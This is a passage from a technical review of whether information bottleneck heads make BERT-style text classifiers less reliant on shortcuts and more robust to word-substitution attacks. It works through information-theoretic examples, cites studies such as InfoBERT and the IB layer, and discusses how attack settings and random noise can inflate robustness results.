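When C determines the label, the bottleneck keeps C and discards the shortcut S. The loss β·I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) is β − 1 for C alone, β − 0.531 for S alone and 1.469β − 1 for both. For any β between 0 and 1, C alone has the lowest loss. Including S as well adds 0.469 bits to I(X;Z). These bits record whether the keyword matches the verdict in each text, which gives no further information about the label. If C were a richer feature, such as how enthusiastic the reviewer is, the head would still need to keep only the one bit that determines the label.

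When the core feature and the shortcut both match every training label, the loss is β − 1 whichever one the head keeps. The objective therefore doesn't favor the core feature, and something else about training must determine which one the head keeps.

Compression favours the keyword over the core feature when the keyword predicts the label better. For example, reviewers might sometimes tick the wrong rating, so that even a perfect reading of the text matches the recorded rating only 90% of the time, while the keyword matches it 95% of the time. Adding the core feature C to the keyword S then yields 0.115 more bits about the label for 0.584 more bits about the text, which is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.197. The head keeps only the shortcut when β is between about 0.197 and 0.714, and keeps nothing when β is higher.

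If the keyword later becomes uninformative, a classifier that uses only S scores 50%, while one that uses only C still scores 90%. A classifier that uses both features also falls to 50%. In training, the label agrees with S in 68% of the texts where the two features disagree, so the classifier with both features follows S whenever they conflict. It therefore makes the same predictions as the S-only classifier, though its confidence is better calibrated. No value of β produces the 90% classifier, because C alone always has a loss 0.183 higher than S alone.

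This comparison covers only the four simple deterministic codes, but a real head could use others. For example, a three-valued code could record whether both features point to "positive", both point to "negative", or they disagree. It uses 1.444 bits, gives 0.816 bits about the label, and beats all four codes for β between about 0.094 and 0.230. A classifier with this code guesses when the features disagree, so it would score 70% once the keyword became uninformative. Moderate compression can therefore weaken a shortcut even in this unfavourable setting. A noisy head, which can keep part of a feature, would shift the boundaries again. Neither option gives C an advantage over S, because the objective rewards each feature only for how well it predicts the training label.

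### Why a shortcut is not a nuisance

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a general version of the favourable result. They define a *nuisance* N as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label. If z keeps all the information that the text holds about the label, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the surplus, meaning the information in z beyond what the task needs. When the surplus is zero, z contains no information about any nuisance. In the example where C determines the label, keeping only C uses 1 bit, which is what the task needs, so the surplus is zero.

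The keyword predicts the label, so it is not a nuisance under this definition. The nuisance in the example is whether the keyword matches the label on a given text, since a match is equally likely for positive and negative reviews. Removing that information is enough when C determines the label, because z then reveals nothing about the keyword beyond what the label implies. But when S and C both predict the label imperfectly, z must include both to keep all the label information, and the theorem does not protect against the shortcut.

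### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, base their theory on the same distinction. They call core features *fully informative* if, once these are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and *partially informative* otherwise. Their simplest example of the fully informative case is the one above, where C determines the label and S usually agrees with it. They also give an example in which the shortcut predicts the label better than the core features do, and note that a bottleneck would then exclude the core features.

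They argue that most datasets labelled by humans have fully informative core features, because people labelling a picture of a cow look at the animal and not at the grass. Such features would help bottleneck heads, but training depends on how much of that information the model can extract. If a small model can recognise a recommendation only 90% of the time, the keyword may still be the better predictor available to it, even when the full meaning of the review determines the label.

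To handle partially informative features, Ahuja and colleagues add a second constraint. They assume the training data comes from several environments, such as different websites, and that the strength of the shortcut varies between them. The constraint, taken from *invariant risk minimisation*, requires a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. If the keyword matches the label 95% of the time on one website and 85% on another, the best probability to assign when it appears differs between the two, so a representation based on the keyword violates the constraint. A core feature that matches 90% of the time everywhere satisfies it. Among the accurate predictors that satisfy the constraint, the combined method chooses the one with the lowest entropy.

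The invariance constraint and the entropy penalty each remove a shortcut that the other can miss. Suppose the label is a noisy copy of the core feature, a first shortcut is a noisy copy of the core feature, and a second shortcut is a noisy copy of the label. The second shortcut carries information about the label's noise, but the invariance constraint excludes it because its reliability changes between environments. The constraint allows the classifier to use the first shortcut alongside the core feature, but the entropy penalty removes that shortcut because it adds bits without improving the prediction.

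The main theorem has a separate part for each type of core feature. The part on fully informative features concerns linear classification and assumes the following:

- The input is an invertible linear mixture of core and spurious features.
- The label depends on which side of a fixed plane the core features fall, apart from random flips at a fixed rate below one half.
- The core features are bounded and stay clear of the plane, and every value they take at test time has already occurred in training.
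- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero.

Under these conditions, every solution that has the lowest achievable error and, among those, the lowest entropy generalises to new environments, with or without the invariance constraint. Ordinary training fails to generalise, as does training with the invariance constraint alone.

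For partially informative features, the theorem covers linear regression with squared loss. It requires the invariance constraint and more than 2d sufficiently varied training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the input were BERT's 768-number representation, the theorem would require more than 1,536 environments. Text classifiers are rarely trained on data from more than a handful of sources, and if the keyword were equally reliable in all of them, the constraint could not rule it out.

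Another of their theorems, on the two-feature example, shows that in the favourable setting the bottleneck speeds up a correction that unlimited training would make anyway. Ordinary gradient descent eventually learns to ignore the shortcut, but very slowly. When the shortcut agreed with the core feature 90% of the time, the penalty reduced the shortcut's weight to at most 0.001 of the core feature's weight, while the same training time without the penalty left the ratio at 0.09 or more. The speedup could matter a great deal in fine-tuning, where training usually stops after a few passes through the data.

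### Coloured digits and other image tests

Ahuja and colleagues tested their methods on images, using the variance of the representation as a stand-in for its entropy. The table shows percentage accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer holds.

| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape determines the label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
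| Coloured digits, a quarter of labels flipped | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

In the first test, the network classifies images of ten digits, and each digit has a typical colour in training that no longer helps identify it at test time. Shape is enough to identify the digit, and the bottleneck raises accuracy by 11.5 points, as the theory predicts. But the same network reaches 99.0% when trained on digits with random colours, so most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut is still missing. The gain on camera-trap photographs is less certain, because it comes from one test location and three runs, and accuracy under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

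The second test reproduces the unfavourable setting almost exactly. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time at test time.

The bottleneck's 50.2%, though far above 16.8%, is about what a classifier would score by ignoring the image. Ahuja and colleagues selected the penalty weights for this test on data from the test environment. There, a classifier that learns nothing scores higher than one that follows the colour, so the search would favour a penalty strong enough to remove all information from the representation. When they selected the weights on training-environment data instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. In the first test, by contrast, the bottleneck's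 gain was about the same with either selection procedure. VIBERT's transfer results also relied on development data from each target, so they need particular caution if its shortcuts were more predictive than the core features it could extract.

*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) repeated the test with flipped labels. Ordinary training and the bottleneck alone both scored 9.94%, almost exactly what a classifier would score by using colour alone. The bottleneck with the invariance constraint scored 43.8%, still worse than random guessing.

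They also show that compression can be harmful when both features separate the training labels perfectly. In one of their examples, the core feature has six equally likely values, three for each label, so recording it takes 2.58 bits. The shortcut has two values within each environment and needs 1 bit. A linear representation cannot merge the three values for each label, so minimising entropy selects the shortcut. When the shortcut reverses at test time, the error is 100%. A nonlinear head could reduce the core feature to 1 bit, the same as the shortcut, if it learned to merge those values.

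In a related experiment, the shortcut had lower entropy than the core feature, but the core feature separated the classes by a much wider margin, which helps ordinary training find it. Ordinary training had an error of 16% to 18%. The bottleneck raised the error to 50%, no better than guessing, in every version of the experiment.

Deng and Jia's solution learns features with a bottleneck, constructs two examples in which those features take opposite extreme values, and asks a person to label each one. If the labels are the same, the features do not affect the true answer, so the method removes them and starts again. It scored 60.0% on the coloured digits with flipped labels. Wang and Culotta's check on "spielberg" and "kevin" uses the same logic.

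*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) proposes a way to find such shortcuts without human input. It assumes that, once the latent dimensions of a representation encode separate features, the shortcuts are in the dimensions that correlate most strongly with the label. It then targets those dimensions, which an information bottleneck would be most likely to keep. The assumption holds if a shortcut keyword predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and the core feature does so 90% of the time. But if the core feature determines the label, the same rule would mistake the core feature for a shortcut. Without outside knowledge, the statistics of a single training set cannot show which feature is the shortcut. Other objectives model nuisance features in a separate representation.

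### How hard a feature is to learn

When the core feature and the shortcut predict the training labels equally well, the network's inductive biases determine which one it uses. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, which is known as *simplicity bias*. Finding a keyword is much easier than working out whether a reviewer recommends a film, so the network is likely to learn the keyword first.

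In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its *availability*. They generated inputs from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. When that feature was amplified 64 times, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even when it was right only 85% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

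Multiplying a feature by 64 does not change how much information it carries about the label. Mutual information therefore does not reflect a feature's scale, which strongly affects whether a network uses it. A penalty on I(X;Z) counts the keyword and the recommendation as one bit each, however much harder the recommendation is to recognise.

Simple shortcuts also delay the learning of core features. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of binary values in which a complex core feature determined the label and a simpler shortcut feature usually agreed with the label. The simpler or more reliable the shortcut, the longer the network took to learn the core feature. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the core feature even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. But the shortcut stayed in the representation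 afterwards, in a largely separate group of neurons.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data made these networks more robust mainly by reducing the weights from the shortcut neurons. This helps explain why Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure, which also retrains only the last layer, can succeed even though the layers below it still encode the shortcut. A bottleneck could plausibly help at the same point, because the shortcut is redundant when a core feature determines the label.

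### The length of a rule and the information in a representation

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use compression in a different sense to predict which feature a network will learn. They imagine sending the labels of N training examples to somebody who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a predictive model, then whatever extra bits are needed to correct its predictions. The total length is

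L(p) + N·E[ −log₂ p(y|x) ]

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p. Describing the model is a one-off cost, while the cost of imperfect predictions grows with the number of examples. Marty and colleagues predict that a network will learn the features used by the model with the shortest total description.

As an invented example, suppose that a keyword rule takes 200 bits to describe and a rule for recognising recommendations takes 2,000. If the recommendation determines the label and the keyword is right 90% of the time, the keyword rule needs 0.469 extra bits per example to encode the labels. The longer rule gives a shorter total description after 1,800/0.469, or about 3,800 examples. If both rules are always right, the keyword rule gives the shorter total at every dataset size, so more data of the same kind never favours the longer rule.

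Suppose the keyword is right 95% of the time and the recommendation 90%. The keyword rule is both shorter and more accurate, so the recommendation rule alone never gives a shorter total description. If a rule combining both features takes 2,200 bits, it gives a shorter total description than the keyword rule after about 17,400 examples. As in the bottleneck example, its predictions would still follow the keyword whenever the two features disagreed.

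More data can even make a classifier less robust. Suppose the core feature is simple but imperfect, and a complicated set of cues specific to the training environments predicts the label better. Those cues improve prediction enough to justify their longer description only when the dataset is large. Marty and colleagues therefore expect that in some tasks the network uses the core feature only within an intermediate range of dataset sizes, relying on simple shortcuts below that range and complicated ones above it.

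They tested these predictions on handwritten digits, again asking whether each digit was below 5. In the first experiment, colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always matched it. The networks moved from colour to shape as the training set grew. In the second, 15% of the labels were flipped, so shape was right 85% of the time. Colour was useless on its own because its meaning reversed between two equally common environments, but each image also carried one of 50 watermarks specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify an image's environment and then use colour to predict the label. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data.

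Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by training networks on progressively larger samples and adding up the excess loss on new examples before learning was complete. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976. The switch was more gradual than the theory predicts because networks used a mixture of features around the switching point. The tests used small networks with two hidden layers, and the theory assumes that competing models use entirely separate features, which is unlikely to hold for language.

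L(p) is the length of the rule, counted once for the whole dataset, while I(X;Z) is the amount of information the representation keeps about each input. Either can be large when the other is small. Recognising the environment from the watermarks requires a long rule with 100 memorised patterns, but the rule outputs only one bit per image. Copying every word of a review into z takes a very short rule but may keep thousands of bits. VIBERT's hypothesis, that shallow features are many and deep ones are few, concerns only the number of bits kept.

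A bottleneck head therefore does not counteract simplicity bias when the two features predict equally well. Penalising the length of the rule would make matters worse by favouring the keyword. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help instead. A pretrained model already contains much of the structure that complex rules require, so it would need less task data to justify using them. If so, a better language model could reduce reliance on a keyword without a bottleneck.

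There is some evidence for the same pattern in text. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which the amount of fine-tuning data a model needed to use the relevant feature depended on how easily it could extract that feature compared with the spurious one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) introduced the transmission-based measure of ease of extraction that Mendelson and Belinkov later used. The measure reflects both whether the representation contains the feature and how much effort it takes to learn the feature from it.

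However, shortcuts in text are sometimes harder to extract than the target features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured description lengths in GPT-2 for several artificial toxicity tasks. The description of the spurious feature was 0.29 to 3.42 times as long as that of the target feature, so in some tasks the spurious feature was much harder to extract. This line of work concerns ease of extraction before training on a task. Mendelson and Belinkov measured it after training, so their results do not conflict with this work.

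"Compression" can also mean *pruning*, which removes parts of a trained network. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates made image classifiers both easier to prune and less dependent on shortcuts. Most of their tests cover the favourable case, in which the core feature determines the label and the shortcut is imperfect. Their result is not direct evidence about I(X;Z), but it provides an easy baseline to run. Researchers who credit a bottleneck with greater robustness should first check whether a larger learning rate achieves the same.

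### Low mutual information as a sign of a shortcut

If a shortcut is a short summary of the input, a network that relies on it might need to keep less information than one that does not. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* by tracking I(X;Z) during training. They trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with a small white patch in a corner of every training image of an even digit. I(X;Z) rose at first, then fell sharply as the networks came to rely on the patch. Loss on test images without patches began to rise at about the same point.

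They then varied the share of even digits with a patch from 50% to 100%. I(X;Z) settled at a lower value the more reliable the patch was, but it fell sharply during training only when the share was 100%. They found a similar pattern in photographs of faces selected so that everyone labelled male had black hair and everyone labelled female had blond hair. I(X;Z) kept rising when they trained on data without this shortcut, but settled at a lower value when they trained on data with it.

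Mutual information is very hard to estimate in ordinary networks, so Adnan and colleagues calculated an upper bound on I(X;Z) using a theoretical approximation for infinitely wide ones. They did not add a compression penalty, so the experiments do not show that increasing β would make a network more reliant on shortcuts. Networks without shortcuts may have needed more information only because their task was harder.

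Still, the association is the opposite of what the case for bottleneck heads might suggest. A head can have a low I(X;Z) whether it has kept only the reviewer's verdict or only the director's name. An editing test like Ravuru and Srivastava's could show which one it kept.

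## Bottleneck layers against word substitution: InfoBERT and the IB layer

Ravuru and Srivastava edit a text to remove one suspected shortcut. In a word-substitution attack, an algorithm instead picks edits that change the classifier's answer. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups used such attacks to test bottlenecks on BERT-era text classifiers, and some reported far larger gains than VIBERT's.

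TextFooler, a typical attack, ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct label. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it searches for replacements with a similar *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a word, and picks the one that lowers this probability most. It stops when the predicted label changes or it runs out of permitted edits. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from BERT's predictions of which words fit the context. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes and swaps letters, and TextBugger edits both words and letters.

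The usual score is *accuracy under attack*, the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. If a classifier labels 930 of 1,000 reviews correctly and the attack flips 680 of those 930, its accuracy under attack is 25%. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, here 680 out of 930, or 73%.

### Manipulable features and spurious ones

A feature is manipulable if an attacker can change it without changing what the text means. This is different from being spurious, and a feature can have either property without the other. In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) show a film review that calls the acting and music "astounding". When an attack replaced the word with "dumbfounding", BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. "Astounding" is a core feature because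 it is real praise, but a classifier that depends on that exact word is easy to fool.

Spielberg's name, by contrast, is a shortcut with no synonyms, so an attack limited to synonyms can do little with it. A classifier that read only directors' names would probably score well under such an attack and still misjudge a bad Spielberg film. Other shortcuts are incidental words that an attacker can easily swap, such as "perhaps", and stopping a classifier from relying on them also removes a point of attack.

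The theoretical case for compression is stronger against word substitution than against shortcuts. If the label depends only on the reviewer's opinion, then the choice between two equally strong words of praise is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, and a representation that keeps only the information needed to predict the label discards it. But this argument applies only to texts like those in the training data. Attackers look for unusual wordings, and the loss does not directly constrain how the encoder represents them.

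Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, tested VIB on an artificial problem with two numerical features. The first ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always matches the label. The second has a sign that matches the label 90% of the time, but it only ranges from −1 to 1, so a small change can reverse its sign. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the first, core feature here, but the trained VIB classifier used both, and changing the second by 1 was enough to fool it. Korshunova and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the training procedure, the approximate loss or something else.

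In the second problem, one feature matches the label 95% of the time and 100 others are each only weakly related to it. An attacker can reverse the weak features by shifting each one slightly. Korshunova and colleagues expected compression to favour the strong feature, and VIB was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier, but only when it drew z at random at test time. The ideal loss doesn't favour the strong feature, because the sign of the weak features' average predicts the label about 99.9% of the time and also takes one bit to record. The ideal bottleneck would therefore keep the weak features, and the robustness may have come from the noise in z.

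### InfoBERT: a bottleneck on word embeddings

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, added two terms to the fine-tuning loss. The first is a bottleneck on the word embeddings at the bottom of the network, so that everything above them serves as the classifier. BERT-Large uses 1,024 numbers per word, which makes the information in a whole sentence too hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise an upper bound that treats each word separately:

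I(X;Z) ≤ n · Σ I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ)

Here n is the number of words, Xᵢ is the word in position i and Zᵢ is its embedding. InfoBERT uses an estimate that compares how well an embedding matches its own word with how well it matches others, instead of the VIB bound. In the version it adopts, this comparison depends on distances between embeddings. The penalty falls as the embeddings of different words move closer together, which should reduce how much a swapped word changes the input to the layers above.

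InfoBERT also proves that the gap in I(Z;Y) between original and attacked texts is at most a constant plus terms that grow with I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ). Stronger compression does not shrink the constant, so the theorem supports lowering I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ) but does not guarantee any particular accuracy. It also assumes that each word has one fixed embedding. In that case, I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ) falls only if different words end up with identical embeddings. The training penalty only pulls embeddings closer together, so the theorem is a loose guide to the method.

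The second term instead increases the information that the sentence representation shares with selected words. For each word, Wang and colleagues measure how sharply the loss responds to a small change in the embedding. They treat the most sensitive words as easy to manipulate and the least sensitive, mostly punctuation and words like "the", as useless. For natural language inference, they keep the words ranked between the 50th and 90th percentiles, which they call *anchored features*. In a pair about two women playing cards near a pile of poker chips, these included "two", "playing" and "poker". The rule could exclude the words that matter most, since a word that decides the label is likely to be sensitive.

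Wang and colleagues trained on SNLI and MNLI and tested on Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to defeat existing models. InfoBERT raised accuracy from 26.5% to 28.7% with BERT-Large and from 33.2% to 36.2% with RoBERTa-Large. In a separate ablation with BERT, adding the bottleneck term raised accuracy by 1.2 points, both on its own (from 26.5% to 27.7%) and when combined with the anchored features (from 28.0% to 29.2%).

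The TextFooler results look much more impressive, partly because the test favored InfoBERT. Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler against ordinary BERT on SNLI and tested both models on the resulting pairs. InfoBERT scored 36.7% and ordinary BERT 0%, but any model that differs from BERT has some advantage on examples chosen to defeat BERT. On pairs produced against RoBERTa, ordinary BERT scored 44.9% and InfoBERT 45.4%. When applied to RoBERTa, InfoBERT training added 23.1 points on the pairs made against RoBERTa and 3.2 points on those made against BERT. Running the attack afresh on each defended model, as later papers did, is a fairer test.

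Some of the attacked texts are also poor tests of robustness because the attack changes their meaning. Wang and colleagues describe a case where TextFooler turned "Two girls stand around the vending machines" into "Two girls position around the vending machinery". The premise has the girls kneeling, so the edit removed the word that made the pair a contradiction. In an example they list as valid, the premise describes a young boy in the water and the attack changes "boy" to "man" in the hypothesis. The model switched from entailment to contradiction, and many readers would agree with the new label. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Accuracy under attack therefore partly measures how often a model keeps its original label after the meaning has changed.

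### The IB layer: a bottleneck after the last layer

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) moved the bottleneck to the other end of BERT, adding an *IB layer* between BERT's last layer and the output layer and training it with the VIB loss. They argue that a word embedding cannot show which information matters, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. BERT's last layer has already combined each word with its context, so a bottleneck there can separate relevant from irrelevant information more easily.

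To test this, they attached the bottleneck loss after different layers of BERT. Accuracy improved when they placed it higher, both on clean texts and under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) argues similarly that, in image classifiers, more layers below the bottleneck give the network more chances to separate useful information from noise. Wang and colleagues had found a slight difference in the other direction. With RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI, their bottleneck gave 33.9% on Adversarial NLI when applied to words and 33.8% when applied to the sentence representation. With adversarial training data added, the figures were 56.2% and 55.1%. The two papers use different estimates of I(X;Z) and different tests, so the best position may depend on the method.

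Zhang and colleagues used three datasets: SST-2 (short passages from film reviews), AG News (news on four topics) and IMDB. They chose β and K on development data, setting β to 0.1 for all three datasets and K to 100 for SST-2 and AG News and 200 for IMDB. Each attack could change at most 15% of the words. They attacked 1,000 texts each from SST-2 and AG News and 200 from IMDB, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives percentage accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

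| Classifier | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25.3 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| BERT with FreeLB | 29.5 | 13.6 | 38.3 |
| InfoBERT | 31.5 | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| IB layer | 37.6 | 68.6 | 52.2 |
| IB layer with FreeLB | 40.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 |

The IB layer barely changed accuracy on clean text. Accuracy went from 93.2% to 93.3% on SST-2, from 94.5% to 94.2% on AG News, and stayed at 91.5% on IMDB. FreeLB, a form of *adversarial training*, shifts the word embeddings during training in directions that raise the loss and trains the model to classify the shifted versions correctly. Combining it with the IB layer gave the best result under all four attacks on every dataset. The IB layer alone did not always outperform adversarial training. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it scored 60.7%, while two adversarial training methods scored 62.7% and 63.1%. When Zhang and colleagues lifted the 15% limit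 on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 21.1% with the IB layer and 5.6% without it.

These numbers depend heavily on the attack settings. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured 36.8% for ordinary BERT on AG News under TextFooler, four times Zhang and colleagues' figure, even though they let the attack change 30% of the words. They also limited how often the attack could query the classifier, which may explain part of the difference. InfoBERT reached 47.5% in their tests, a gain of 10.7 points, compared with 55.9 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A 2025 rerun of these baselines, covered in the next section, gives different numbers. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more informative than comparisons between papers.

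Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, put InfoBERT in a family of defences that add a penalty to the loss. They say these defences take little compute to train but tend to bring only limited gains in robustness.

### The effect of β and K

On SST-2, Zhang and colleagues tried ten bottleneck sizes from 50 to 600. Smaller layers did better under TextFooler, with little loss of clean accuracy, until the layer became so small that accuracy under attack dropped sharply. They then fixed the bottleneck size K at 100 and varied β from 0 to 6. As β increased, accuracy under attack rose and then fell. They regard the layer at β = 0 as an ordinary linear layer, so the initial rise suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from adding a layer. The improvement could still come from the noise or from the penalty, the same ambiguity as in VIBERT's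 ablation.

These values of β are surprisingly large, because under the standard VIB loss no representation can do better than an empty one once β reaches 1. Yet at β = 1 the two sentiment classes still formed clearly separate clusters in a plot of z. At β = 5 the clusters had moved close together, and clean accuracy fell significantly only at β = 10. One possible explanation is that the software averages the KL term over the dimensions of z instead of summing it. With K = 100, a β of 0.1 would then correspond to 0.001 in the usual form. Whatever the cause, another implementation would need a new search for β rather than reusing 0.1.

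Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the layer keeps better features. They used SST-2's human sentiment labels for single words to measure how much a prediction depends on words that agree with the sentiment of the whole sentence. They blanked out each word's embedding in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the correct label. On texts that TextFooler had edited, the words that agreed with the sentence's sentiment contributed −7.9% of the total effect in ordinary BERT and +4.6% with the IB layer. In one sentence, the IB layer's prediction depended mainly on "joyless", while ordinary BERT's depended more on "perhaps" and "the".

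This is the closest the paper comes to a test for shortcuts, but the measure rises with accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary BERT classified only 2.7% of the edited texts correctly, against 37.1% for the IB layer, and a model that misclassifies a text will tend to get low scores for the right words. Comparing the two models on clean texts that both classify correctly would separate the features each model uses from the outcome of the attack.

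### A tighter bound, tested on IMDB

Weingarten and colleagues changed the loss instead of the position of the layer. Where the VIB derivation drops the constant H(Y), they put the uncertainty of the classifier's own predictions, capped at H(Y), and call the result the *variational upper bound*, or VUB:

VUB loss = VIB loss − min{ H(Y), H(q) }

H(q) is the average entropy of the predicted label probabilities. The extra term rewards less certain predictions, up to the cap, much as label smoothing does.

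VUB is a tighter bound than the VIB loss with H(Y) left out. But subtracting the full constant H(Y) from the VIB loss gives a bound at least as tight as VUB, because the capped term cannot exceed H(Y), and this correction would not change training. If VUB trains better classifiers, it is probably because it discourages overconfidence, not because the bound is tighter.

To test the method on text, the researchers took a BERT model that classified 93.0% of IMDB test reviews correctly, froze it, and trained new classifiers with a bottleneck on its outputs. They then attacked the first 200 test reviews with DeepWordBug and with PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

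| Loss | β | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug success | PWWS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | none | 93.0 | 54.3 | 100 |
| VIB | 0.001 | 91.0 | 35.1 | 41.6 |
| VUB | 0.001 | 93.2 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| VIB | 0.01 | 90.8 | 41.0 | 62.9 |
| VUB | 0.01 | 92.6 | 30.8 | 50.0 |
| VIB | 0.1 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 99.1 |
| VUB | 0.1 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 100 |

The mildest compression worked best. At β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues chose, almost every attack succeeded. VUB beat VIB at the two lower settings and recovered the clean accuracy VIB lost. Since BERT stayed frozen, the improvement must come from how the new classifier uses BERT's output or from how it responds to the attack. The comparison did not include a classifier with the same shape but no noise or penalty, so the effect of the additional layers remains unknown.

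*The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives a similar entropy term from a second bottleneck, between z and the predicted label, and gives it an adjustable weight. Its experiments again use IMDB, a frozen encoder and the same two attacks, and add CEB to the comparison. The bottleneck models were more robust than the ordinary classifier but usually somewhat less accurate on clean data.

### Better features or a confused attack

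A bottleneck can raise accuracy under attack without improving the features. TextFooler and similar attacks use small differences in the classifier's output to find the important words and the most damaging replacements. If the layer samples z at random for every query, those differences become unreliable. The attack then edits the wrong words, even though a better search might have found an edit that works.

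Hoang and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds random noise to the hidden layers of a trained classifier at test time, without retraining or a bottleneck. In one news text, the noise changed the word that looked most important from "Airlines" to "Yesterday". Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 36.8% to 50.1% on AG News and from 11.9% to 49.1% on IMDB, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on AG News and 0.2 on IMDB. The classifier still relied on the same features. Adding the noise to InfoBERT raised its accuracy under attack on AG News from 47.5% to 64.8%, a larger gain than InfoBERT's own gain over BERT.

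Noise in early layers worked better than noise in later ones, so a bottleneck after the last layer may benefit less from it. The explanation also does not hold for an IB layer that uses the mean of z at test time. The explanation is a particular concern for Weingarten and colleagues' results, because they ran each text through a random layer only once per prediction.

A classifier's confidence can also make an attack less effective. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the output of a film-review classifier so that nearly every prediction had a probability close to 100%, without changing any predicted label. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4% because the probabilities no longer showed which edits were helping. When the attack first rescaled the probabilities to a realistic range, accuracy fell back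 to 17.8%. Raina and colleagues recommend this correction for every robustness test. It matters for bottleneck heads because the penalty and the extra training can both change a classifier's confidence, and VUB's additional term is designed to do so.

Researchers have tested bottlenecks against stronger attacks on images. In 2016, Alemi and colleagues presented robustness to adversarial inputs as one of VIB's main advantages. Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, later reproduced large gains on handwritten digits under a single-step attack, but a 40-step attack restarted from many random points drove VIB's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, some CEB models kept an advantage under the strongest attacks. The best scored 15.8%, compared with 0% for ordinary networks, but results varied widely between random seeds. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler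 Divergences* (2025) still relies on the single-step test to show that a new estimate of mutual information makes bottleneck models more robust on digits.

The text experiments have no equivalent check. Zhang and colleagues and Weingarten and colleagues used standard attacks that make no allowance for a random layer or unusual confidence. Hoang and colleagues concede that an attacker could average repeated queries to recover the original importance of each word, but they leave testing this to others. For the IB layer, a fair comparison would switch off the noise, correct the confidence and include AdvFooler as a baseline. If the layer still had an advantage, that would be better evidence that it had made the classifier less dependent on exact wording. We would still need a test in which a shortcut, such as a director's name, stops predicting the label to show that the classifier had also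 stopped relying on it.

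## Separating task features from nuisance features: DisIB and DIBJudge

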